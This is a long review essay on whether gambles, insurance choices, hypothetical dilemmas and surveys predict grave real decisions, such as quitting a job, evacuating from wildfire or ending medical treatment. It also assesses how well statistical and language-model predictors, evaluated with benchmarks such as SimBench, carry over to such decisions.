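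Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, used a less demanding test. They examined whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one decision also tended to do so in others, even if each person's level of caution varied. They studied 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company that introduced new benefits in 2004, which forced employees to make many of their choices afresh. The employees chose cover for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability, and decided how to invest their retirement savings.

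The rank correlation was 0.59 between the two disability choices and 0.40 between health and drug cover. Between retirement investments and any kind of insurance, it was at most about 0.06. The average over all 15 pairs was 0.19. These correlations are low, but someone's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did. In a simple model that let the general level of caution differ between the six decisions, a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30% of employees.

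So the two studies don't contradict each other, because people can keep their place in the ranking while everyone becomes more cautious about houses than about cars. The ranking is less useful to an adviser than the level of caution, since an adviser who knows only that a client is more cautious than most can't tell what premium the client would pay.

The stakes in the Alcoa choices were also fairly modest. The options typically differed by a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and all the health plans had similar limits on the total an employee could have to pay. An employee who picked the riskiest plan risked paying more for ordinary medical care but had much the same protection against catastrophic bills as under any other plan.

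Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, tested directly whether the size of the stakes matters. They compared the deductibles households chose for three kinds of property insurance with the upper limits they chose for two kinds of liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder harms someone else. Households ranked similarly in risk aversion across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. This is probably the most discouraging result in the insurance research for anyone hoping to learn about grave decisions from small ones, because it concerns the same households, real contracts and the less demanding test of comparing rankings.

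The evidence from flood insurance is more mixed. Each policyholder makes a small decision, which deductible to choose, and a large one, how much of the home's value to insure. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 100,000 households. Over 94% chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77% insured their home for at least its full replacement cost.

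Expected utility can reproduce both choices only by assuming an absurd degree of risk aversion. On the usual scale of relative risk aversion, where square-root utility scores 0.5, the median household's deductible implied a score of 108 and its coverage limit a score of at least 112. A person with $100,000 and a score of 108 would turn down a coin flip that risked losing $1,000, no matter how much they could win.

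Collier and colleagues explained most households' small and large choices better by assuming that people overestimate small probabilities and that each further dollar of loss hurts slightly less than the one before. Both assumptions come from prospect theory, so this is another case of a general pattern from gambles appearing in real choices about large losses. It does not show that the same households were the more cautious ones in both decisions, since two medians can match even if households rank differently in each.

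### Lottery tasks and self-reports

None of these insurance studies compares people's real choices with their behavior in a laboratory gamble. Researchers who have made such comparisons mostly report that gambles are a poor guide to real choices. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, review this work and conclude that lottery tasks generally do worse than asking people how willing they are to take risks. Lottery results are less stable when people repeat the task, correlate only weakly with results on other tasks, and are worse at predicting the risks people take in life.

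Economists tend to distrust self-reports because the answers have no consequences for the person giving them, so Arslan and colleagues investigated what people base them on. They asked 3,493 people in Germany to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and then explain the answer. Respondents mentioned investments 418 times, relationships 399 times, careers 321 times and gambling 59 times. People seem to judge themselves by years of decisions about houses, jobs and marriages, so it is not very surprising that their ratings predict more than ten minutes of lottery choices do.

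Coders who read only the written answers could estimate the writers' ratings to some extent, with a correlation of 0.27. But among respondents who described an identifiable risk, 53% clearly mentioned risks they had taken and only 2% mentioned risks they had avoided. Such accounts could easily miss someone who thought for a year about starting a business and decided against it.

Some of the weakness of lottery tasks is presumably noise. If two measures have reliabilities a and b, meaning how closely each agrees with itself on repetition, then

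observed correlation = true correlation × √(ab).

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them appears as 0.3. The same applies to the Alcoa employees, whose insurance choices mostly offered only two or three options. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistent preferences than it looks, but it is still no more useful for predicting what a particular person will do.

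Gambles that are poor at telling people apart can still be useful for predicting groups. If nearly everyone responds to a task in the same way, the task can't identify the bold people, but it may be very informative about what most people would do. choices13k and the two prediction competitions mostly score predictions about groups. A good score there could be misread as evidence about an individual, such as the client deciding whether to sell her house.

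### Quitting a job on the toss of a coin

Researchers can't order people to leave their jobs or partners, so the economist Steven Levitt found volunteers who would let a coin toss decide. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website he opened in 2013 for people who were struggling to make a decision, which he advertised largely through his Freakonomics podcast and blog. Visitors chose a question, rated their happiness from 1 to 10, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Levitt encouraged them to follow the result and surveyed them two and six months later.

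He analysed 22,511 tosses. Of these, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship, 424 about growing facial hair and 415 about having a child.

Two months later, 56% of respondents had followed the coin toss on important questions and more than 67% on less important ones, compared with about half expected by chance if the toss had no influence. After adjusting for other differences, a toss in favour of change made an important change 11 percentage points more likely and a less important one 36 points more likely.

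People who made an important change were about one point happier than those who didn't. That comparison proves little, because the two groups differed in many other ways. But the coin fell at random, so Levitt could estimate the effect of the change itself:

effect = (happiness after "change" − happiness after "don't") / (share who changed after "change" − share who changed after "don't").

For important decisions, the effect on reported happiness was positive but not statistically significant after two months, and about one standard deviation after six months. In the published version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), people whose coin toss came up in favor of an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

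A full standard deviation is a huge effect, but the formula gives reason for caution. The coin changed the decisions of only about one person in nine, so the two groups' average happiness differed by only about a ninth of a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.11 magnifies that difference ninefold, along with any bias in it. The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision. But a woman who stayed with her husband after the coin came up for leaving, for example, might be unhappier because she had consulted it.

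Levitt checked for other biases by surveying friends and relatives whom some participants had named in advance. People who had followed the coin, according to these friends and relatives, were more likely to answer the two-month survey than those who had ignored it (86% against 80%). He estimates that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if the coin had told them to change. But there were too few happiness ratings from friends and relatives to confirm the causal estimate.

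His volunteers were mostly young, male and educated, and all were undecided enough to consult a coin. The results may suggest that people who can't decide whether to quit tend to wait too long, but they don't show whether quitting would be good for people who don't want to.

The participants' own forecasts may be the most valuable part of the data for predicting decisions. On important questions, such as whether to leave a job, each additional 10 points in someone's stated chance of making a change was associated with about a 6-point higher chance that they made it within two months. On less important questions, such as whether to go on a diet, the figure was only 3 points. The stronger link on important questions offers some reassurance to anyone who relies on hypothetical questions about serious decisions. But these participants were already facing the choices they were asked about, and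 survey questions about imagined dilemmas may not work as well.

People's predictions of their own choices often failed, even when they were certain. Across all questions, about 80% of people who were certain they would make a change did so within two months if the coin toss came out in favor, compared with fewer than half if it came out against. A chance event can settle a decision this closely balanced, and a model could not reliably predict the result from any record of the person's character or past.

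### A benchmark made from real decisions

A benchmark item built from these records would need much more information than a gamble does. Frank's last choice makes little sense without the earlier rounds. An employee's choice of health plan would come with the prices of all the plans, the size of the family and the previous year's medical bills. For someone thinking of quitting, the item would include their own forecast, and the answer would be what they had done six months later. Researchers could also hold out large decisions for testing, for example by fitting a model to households' flood deductibles and checking how well it predicts their coverage limits.

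Plain accuracy would make almost any model look better than it is. Someone who guessed that every Alcoa employee chose the most generous long-term disability cover would be right 69% of the time, and someone who guessed that every flood policy had one of the two lowest deductibles would be right 94% of the time. The benchmark would have to report how much a model improves on such guesses, especially for the minority who chose differently.

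Some of the recorded preferences would reflect the influence of the person selling the policy. In the American flood programme, private insurers sell identical contracts at identical prices and bear none of the risk. Collier and Ragin (2019), in *The Influence of Sellers on Contract Choice*, studied 180,000 households and found that about 12% of new policyholders bought cover exceeding the cost of replacing their home. The share ranged from zero at some insurers to a third at others. A model trained on these records could learn to predict sales practices while appearing to predict customers' fear of floods. An AI adviser built on it might recommend the extra cover to people who don't need it.

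The records also leave out many of the people with the most to lose. Alcoa had about 45,000 active American employees, but fewer than 13,000 met the conditions for the analysis. Those excluded included employees who had declined the company's health insurance and employees who were contributing nothing to their retirement accounts. Flood policies can't show what uninsured households were thinking, and people who left a job in a crisis were unlikely to visit a website about it first.

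Even a large study can include few examples of a rare decision. Levitt's website had about 165,000 visitors in a year, but they tossed the coin only 42 times over whether to adopt a child.

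## Decisions about harm, health and survival

Researchers can't multiply a stranger's pain or a participant's chance of dying by ten, as they can a cash prize. Studies of decisions about harm, health and survival mostly compare what people say in advance with what they do, or want, when they face the decision.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and introduced them to a stranger who was secretly working for the experimenters. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to the stranger, with the full £1 cancelling it, and then watched the stranger's hand react on video. At the end, a random draw multiplied participants' remaining money by up to ten, so they could win as much as £200. The videos were prerecorded, but participants had felt a mild sample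 shock, and FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who doubted the set-up.

Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The people who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. In a separate group of 88 people, 74% had predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

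The two groups answered slightly different questions. The readers said whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks, while the real participants made 20 graded choices. In a second study, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, but only imagined the money and the shocks. They kept about as much money as the real participants. If their choices varied as much as the real ones did, a difference of about £3 could go undetected in groups this small, but not one of £11. So most of the gap seems to come from the thin description rather than from the choice being imaginary. This is a problem for benchmarks like SimBench, whose questions have to be short and self-contained.

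Comparisons between two imagined situations may be more reliable than the amounts measured in each. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online task in which people imagined trading shocks for money. They chose the option with fewer shocks in 46% of trials when a stranger would feel them, and in 37% when they would feel them themselves. Earlier research had also found that people were more reluctant to hurt others than themselves.

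### Trolley problems with real shocks

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. In a laboratory, a student saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. The experimenter said the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, but no mouse was actually shocked.

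Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it. All the students had rated ten standard written dilemmas. Approval of harming one to save more predicted the choice about imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no link. For the choice at the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Measures of empathy and psychopathy did not predict what students did at the cages either. The dilemma ratings did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

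Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Evans and Brandt replied that the two odds ratios did not differ significantly. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and called their own study badly underpowered for that comparison. In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted each student's approval of doing nothing from their approval of acting. The difference predicted the real choices somewhat better (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077). By their calculation, the data favour neither a link between judgements and behaviour nor the absence of one. Bostyn and Roets objected that the subtraction assumes the two ratings matter equally, but a weak link remains possible even on their own analysis.

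Students' disbelief may be a bigger problem. On average, they reported being 55% sure that no shock would come. Only 12 were certain, and removing them did not change the results, but many of the others based their choice partly on a guess about whether the experiment was real.

Bostyn's group later ran experiments with human volunteers, and this time the shocks were real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether two volunteers would get a painful shock or a third would get it instead. According to the abstract, answers to written dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain evenly. A benchmark that recorded only which option they chose would make these people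 look inconsistent, although many had a clear reason to switch, based on who had already been shocked.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) has the longest delay between words and actions. Dickinson recontacted 301 people who had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them new ones in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had earlier let more die when they could have saved them were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed, and people who had always minimised deaths were more likely to minimise losses. It is impressive that any link lasted so long, though losing a dollar is a very mild harm.

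Answers to written dilemmas therefore seem to predict only weakly what a particular person will do, and there is no standard correction for the difference between words and actions. When the choice was real, FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants were more selfish than those who answered on paper, while Bostyn's students were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five. Adding realistic detail to a dilemma doesn't always help. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, judgments about a staged game show resembled those about an imaginary train more than those about an imaginary game show. None of these experiments involved stakes close to the deaths described in the Moral Machine.

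### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When a patient can't speak, doctors usually ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. Ideally, researchers would compare the relative's decision with what the patient wants at that moment, but nobody can find that out. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most studies instead ask patients who can still speak what they would want in imagined medical situations, and separately ask a relative of each patient to guess the answers.

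A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment the patient would need to stay alive. Relatives guessed correctly 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, relatives chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) gives a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

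These percentages can flatter relatives when most patients want the same thing. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered an imagined stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. The relatives' answers matched the patients' in 96% of pairs. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and relatives said yes equally often, so the agreement expected by chance was 95.1% (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. Relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. In another scenario, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot instead, and relatives identified two of them, although overall agreement was 87%.

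This may explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes relatives as "no more reliable than chance". That description fits the stroke study, but whether it fits the 68% average depends on how unevenly patients' answers were split in the other studies.

It is surprisingly hard to make relatives more accurate at predicting a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that discussing those wishes beforehand may not help much, although a 1994 study in the dementia review linked such discussions to a 29% increase in accuracy. Relatives' own attitudes to risk could be part of the difficulty. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own, and suggests that some errors come from differences in risk preference. For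 example, a relative may know that a patient fears severe disability but misjudge what chance of it the patient would accept.

### Wishes that change with illness

Many people write an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. It is useful only if those wishes stay the same. Older reviews found that they mostly do, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites one in which about 30% of patients changed their minds.

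In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews missed much of this instability because they relied on studies in which patients were questioned only twice, over short intervals. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

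Some of that increase is probably noise, because the review counts a patient as changing if any answer ever differs. Suppose a patient has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, through inattention or a bad day. If researchers ask twice, the chance that the answers differ is

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18%.

If they ask seven times, the most in any of the studies, it is 52%. So a study could find that half its patients changed even if none of them really did.

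But noise can't easily explain why the changes were related to patients' circumstances. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless tended to give more weight to comfort and less to living longer, and in one study those who misunderstood their prognosis tended to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing families to make decisions as they arise instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance.

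### Statistical and language-model predictors

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes their plan to train it by surveying large numbers of people about imagined medical situations. The model would learn to predict answers to hypothetical questions, the same kind of answers researchers use to test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes.

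Critics objected that predicting a patient's preferences from demographics does not respect the patient as an individual. Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, such as their social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the proposal, while the proposers respond to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The proposers still write about what the P4 would do "if realized", and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than relatives do.

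Any accuracy figure for such a system will depend heavily on what it had to predict. Suppose a model is right about 68% of patients' current yes-or-no answers, as relatives are, and that 30% of patients will have changed their answer by the time it matters. If the model's errors are unrelated to those changes, it will match the later wishes

0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 57%

of the time. A model that predicted every current answer correctly would reach only 70%.

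Developers could train on hospital records instead, but the treatment a patient received may not be the one they wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a multi-hospital study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders might learn how hospitals treat patients but little about what patients want.

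A better test would use patients who can still decide. Before a doctor offers dialysis, a model could predict whether the patient will accept it, and researchers could compare the prediction with the patient's decision. That decision would at least be a real choice about treatment, although patients who are awake may want different things from those who are dying and can't speak.

### Who stays behind in a wildfire

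In a wildfire, many households must decide within hours whether to evacuate, and most can report afterwards what they did. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from three American fires to test FLARE, a system that predicts whether a person evacuated. A language model first estimates how threatened the person felt and how much danger they saw to their home, then reasons from these perceptions to predict the decision. The system also stores its past mistakes and retrieves similar ones for each new case.

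On data from all three fires combined, the best version of FLARE was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Chen and colleagues also trained models on one fire and tested them on another in a different state. The table shows how often each model was right overall and how often it was right about the people who stayed. FLARE uses Claude 3.5 here, which Anthropic has long since replaced.

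| Model | Kincade fire: accuracy | Kincade: stayers identified | Marshall fire: accuracy | Marshall: stayers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 76.5% | 87% | 87.0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% | 23% | 57.1% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 19% | 62% | 65% |
| Random forest | 80% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The random forest had the highest accuracy on the Kincade fire because it predicted that everyone would leave, and about 80% did. It would have been useless to a rescue team looking for the people who had stayed. For every 100 people, FLARE missed about three who stayed and wrongly predicted that about 21 others would stay. FLARE is less accurate, but it does less harm if missing someone who stayed is at least a third worse than a false alarm, and most emergency planners would consider it worse than that.

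The models predict decisions that people actually made, which makes the study unusually relevant to tail decisions. But these predictions are not forecasts, because the models used answers that people gave after the fire. Someone who fled may remember feeling more threatened than they did at the time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that memory could distort the data. Their surveys also left out what people knew about shelters and alternative routes, and could not include anyone who died.

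Surveys taken after a fire also cannot show whether people would have predicted their own behaviour correctly. To find out, researchers would have to ask residents about their plans before the fire season and return to the same households after a fire. In Levitt's coin-toss data, people's forecasts about important changes had some predictive value, but those people had weeks to act and were not facing a fire.

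### Choices that change the chooser

A patient may want something different after falling ill because the illness has changed what they care about. Ullmann-Margalit saw the same difficulty in the decision to have children, and the philosopher L. A. Paul developed it into a broader argument in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. As Paul summarises the case in *Transformative Choice* (2015), someone deciding whether to become a parent can't know what being a parent would be like for them until they are one, so they can't say how much they would value it. Becoming a parent may also change their preferences.

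*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) presents Paul's argument as a challenge to anyone who justifies choices by their expected utility to explain how a person could determine the value of a transformative outcome.

Suppose a woman values her present life at 6 and expects, by her present preferences, to value life with a child at 4. If she had a child, she would come to value that life at 9. Giving her later preferences a weight of w, and assuming that both sets of values share a scale, having a child is worth

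4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w,

which is more than 6 if w is above 0.4. Her preferences alone don't settle what w should be. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, raise this as an open question about whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand.

Paul argues that a childless person can't rationally decide to have a child by imagining what it would be like and assigning values on that basis. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she denies concluding that nobody can rationally make this decision. She suggests that people can choose a new kind of life in order to discover what it is like.

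One reply is to treat the unknown value as another uncertainty. If the experience of similar parents suggests a 70% chance that the woman would value parenthood at 9 and a 30% chance that she would value it at 2, the average is 6.9, which she can compare with 6. Paul would answer that statistics about other people don't tell her how she herself would change. This seems right, but people often have to act on averages, as a patient does when choosing an operation. Averaging still doesn't settle how much weight her later preferences deserve.

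Other philosophers think people can rely on values and commitments they already endorse, without having to imagine the experience. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* questions whether Paul's version of decision theory produces the conflict she describes between choosing rationally and choosing authentically.

Whoever is right, a benchmark can still score predictions of whether the woman has a child. Using her choice as the correct answer to what she prefers is much harder to justify, because she might rank the options differently before and after. A benchmark builder could avoid choosing between the two rankings by keeping dated records of what she said she wanted, what she did and how she judged it some years later, and scoring predictions of each separately. For an unconscious patient who never recovers, the builder could record only the patient's earlier wishes.

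## How well predictive models carry over to unfamiliar decisions

FLARE trained models on one wildfire and tested them on another in a different state. This tests transfer, which is how accurately a model predicts a kind of decision or population absent from the data used to fit it. Any model of tail decisions will depend on transfer, because its training data will include few such decisions or none. The best-documented tests of transfer are much easier, such as moving from one set of gambles to another, and models often do badly even on those.

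### From one set of gambles to another

Neural networks trained on either CPC15 or choices13k predicted choices less accurately on the other dataset, even though the problems in both come from the same space. A network trained on CPC15 predicted the share of people choosing an option with an error of about 7 percentage points on new CPC15 problems and about 17 on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k also did worse on CPC15 than on their own data, despite training on almost 90 times as many problems as CPC15 contains.

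Participants in CPC15 and choices13k behaved differently, most clearly when one option was plainly better. Suppose option A has a 5% chance of paying $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96, while option B has a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. For any amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. This is called stochastic dominance, and it is hard to think of a good reason to choose B. In CPC15, the dominant option usually received between 84% and 100% of choices. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

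Much of the difference looks like noise. One can correct for it by assuming that 27.6% of the choices13k participants guessed, while the rest had the same preferences as the CPC15 participants but followed them less reliably. If the CPC15 network predicts that a share q of people will choose an option, the corrected prediction is

q′ = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × q^0.624 / (q^0.624 + (1 − q)^0.624).

A correction with only two adjustable parameters closes more than half of the gap between the CPC15 network and networks trained on choices13k. For example, it lowers a prediction of 95% to 76%.

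A model trained on choices13k has partly learned how online workers behave when a choice is worth a few cents. It may predict that a quarter of people will pick an option that has no advantage over the other, which would be a strange assumption about patients choosing between two operations. The low stakes may not be the cause, since the CPC15 participants also played for small sums, but the organisers recruited and supervised them differently. A larger dataset would not have removed the noise, because the extra data would have come from the same kind of participant.

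### Forecast intervals for a new group of people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer across 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Thirty of the groups came from a single study of risk preferences around the world. All participants stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. Payment rules varied, and one paper mixed real losses with hypothetical ones.

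Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility and a later version of prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, the machine-learning methods predicted slightly better in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than a random forest's.

They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a ratio of 1 means the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted to that group. The 81% forecast interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes transferred just as well as prospect theory, but its errors were sometimes much larger.

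A forecast interval is a range meant to contain the result of the next attempt, whereas a confidence interval is usually a range for an average. Andrews and colleagues had 44 groups, which gave them 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to train on one and test on another. They calculated the error for each and used the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of their forecast interval.

Now suppose a 45th group arrives, drawn in the same way as the others. There are then 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs, and the next attempt is equally likely to be any of them. A share of 43/45 of these pairs involve only the original groups, and at least 95% of those have errors no higher than the upper limit. The next error is therefore within the upper limit with a probability of at least 0.95 × 43/45, or about 91%. The same is true of the lower limit, so the chance that the error respects both is at least

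2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1,

which is slightly more than 81%.

This guarantee fails if the new group isn't drawn like the old ones. Andrews and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee for that case. Let Γ be the most by which any kind of dataset can be over- or under-represented in the new population compared with the old one. After reweighting the interval to allow for the difference, the guarantee falls to

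2 × 0.95 × 43/(44 + Γ²) − 1.

When Γ is 3, this is 54%, and when Γ is above about 6, there is no guarantee. A dataset of families' decisions to end medical treatment never occurs among laboratory lotteries, so no finite Γ applies, and the 44 groups provide no guarantee about how well a model would predict those decisions.

The random forest's failures seem to come more from unfamiliar lotteries than from unfamiliar people. In the 30 groups from the worldwide study, almost everyone had valued the same 27 lotteries, and there the machine-learning methods transferred about as well as the economic theories. Andrews and colleagues explain why with an invented example in which the training data contain only a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. A utility function can fit this perfectly, and so can a rule that predicts $3 for every lottery. In a country where people value the same lottery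 at $4, both are wrong by $1. But if a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the utility function predicts a little under $11, while the other rule still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

The real data show the same pattern. In three of the groups, experimenters varied the probabilities but never the prizes. The random forest's errors in other groups averaged about 5.5 times those of prospect theory when it was trained on one of these three, and 1.4 times when it was trained on one of the rest.

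Theory is a good guide to unfamiliar decisions only if it holds for those decisions. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the prizes grew, but a power utility function predicts no such change, no matter how carefully it is fitted to choices with small prizes.

Models can also combine theory with machine learning. In the final version of their paper on CPC18, Plonsky and colleagues describe BEAST-GB, a machine-learning model whose inputs include the description of each gamble and the predictions of the psychological model BEAST. It predicted the choices in choices13k better than neural networks that learned from the data alone, and it also did well on experiments it had not trained on. Those experiments still involved gambles for small sums, so the result supports this approach but doesn't show that it works for grave decisions.

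### Centaur's shortcuts

Centaur, the language model trained on Psych-101, was meant to transfer much more widely. It was tested on participants left out of the training data and on experiments that differed from those in it. One had a new cover story, another had an extra option, and a third was about logical reasoning, which Psych-101 did not cover. Centaur predicted people's answers in all of these tests better than the language model it was built from.

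Critics doubted that Centaur's predictions came from understanding the tasks. They deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to give one particular response every time. In several tasks, Centaur still predicted what the original participants had chosen, although someone following the new instructions would have answered differently. It may have been relying on patterns in participants' earlier answers. For example, a person who has picked the left-hand slot machine ten times in a row will probably pick it again.

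Using such patterns is reasonable when the goal is to predict the next trial, and the criticism doesn't make Centaur's scores on new participants wrong. But a model that depends on earlier trials has much less information to use when someone faces a choice for the first time, such as whether to donate a kidney. Centaur's performance on single questions therefore matters for predicting these decisions.

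### What a SimBench score measures

SimBench provides such a test, because all its questions are self-contained. Hu and colleagues score a model by comparing its predicted distribution of answers, Q, with people's real answers, P, and with an even split across the options, U. They measure the gap between two distributions by the total variation distance, or TVD, which is the share of answers one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The score is

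S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q)/TVD(P, U)).

Suppose 80% of people answer yes. An even split is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% yes is off by 18 points, 40% less than the even split, so it scores 40. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero on questions where people split evenly.

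The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Centaur, which was trained on 160 psychology experiments, scored 8.5. A version of the same underlying model with ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, scored 16.6. So training on the experiments helped less with a broad mix of questions than instruction tuning did.

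Models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes, and worse on choices13k and the Moral Machine. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gap between values and actions. "Actions" seems a little strong, since choices13k involves small bonuses and the Moral Machine involves hypothetical dilemmas about cars. But if models already predict choices between gambles less accurately than stated opinions, there is no reason to assume they predict grave decisions any better.

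The effect of instruction tuning depended on how much people disagreed. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, it raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as answers became more divided, and disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the untuned ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training, which rewards a single best answer even when people give several. A tuned model might therefore predict patients' choices well for a treatment that almost all of them accept and badly for one that a third refuse, where a prediction would be most useful.

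Models also did worse when asked about specific groups. Scores fell by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, but by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so these drops are probably larger than on typical questions. Still, religion is one of the traits that the proposed Patient Preference Predictor would use, and it is likely to matter in many decisions about ending or prolonging a life.

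### Scores for newer models

Language models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and SimBench gives some reason to expect better predictions from newer ones. Scores rose steadily with model size and, across eight models, correlated closely with scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). However, giving a model more time to reason did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5.

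Later benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so their scores can't be compared directly with 40.8. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports results on the SOUL-Index, which combines tests of conversation, social simulation, cognition, role play and judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained specifically to imitate users scored 65.7.

Newer or larger models aren't always better at simulating people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) evaluated 12 models on 30 tests of people's attitudes and behavior around online security. OpenAI's smallest models averaged 60.3, while its larger ones averaged 56.5. GPT-5 models scored less than three points higher than GPT-4.1 models, and extra reasoning again didn't help.

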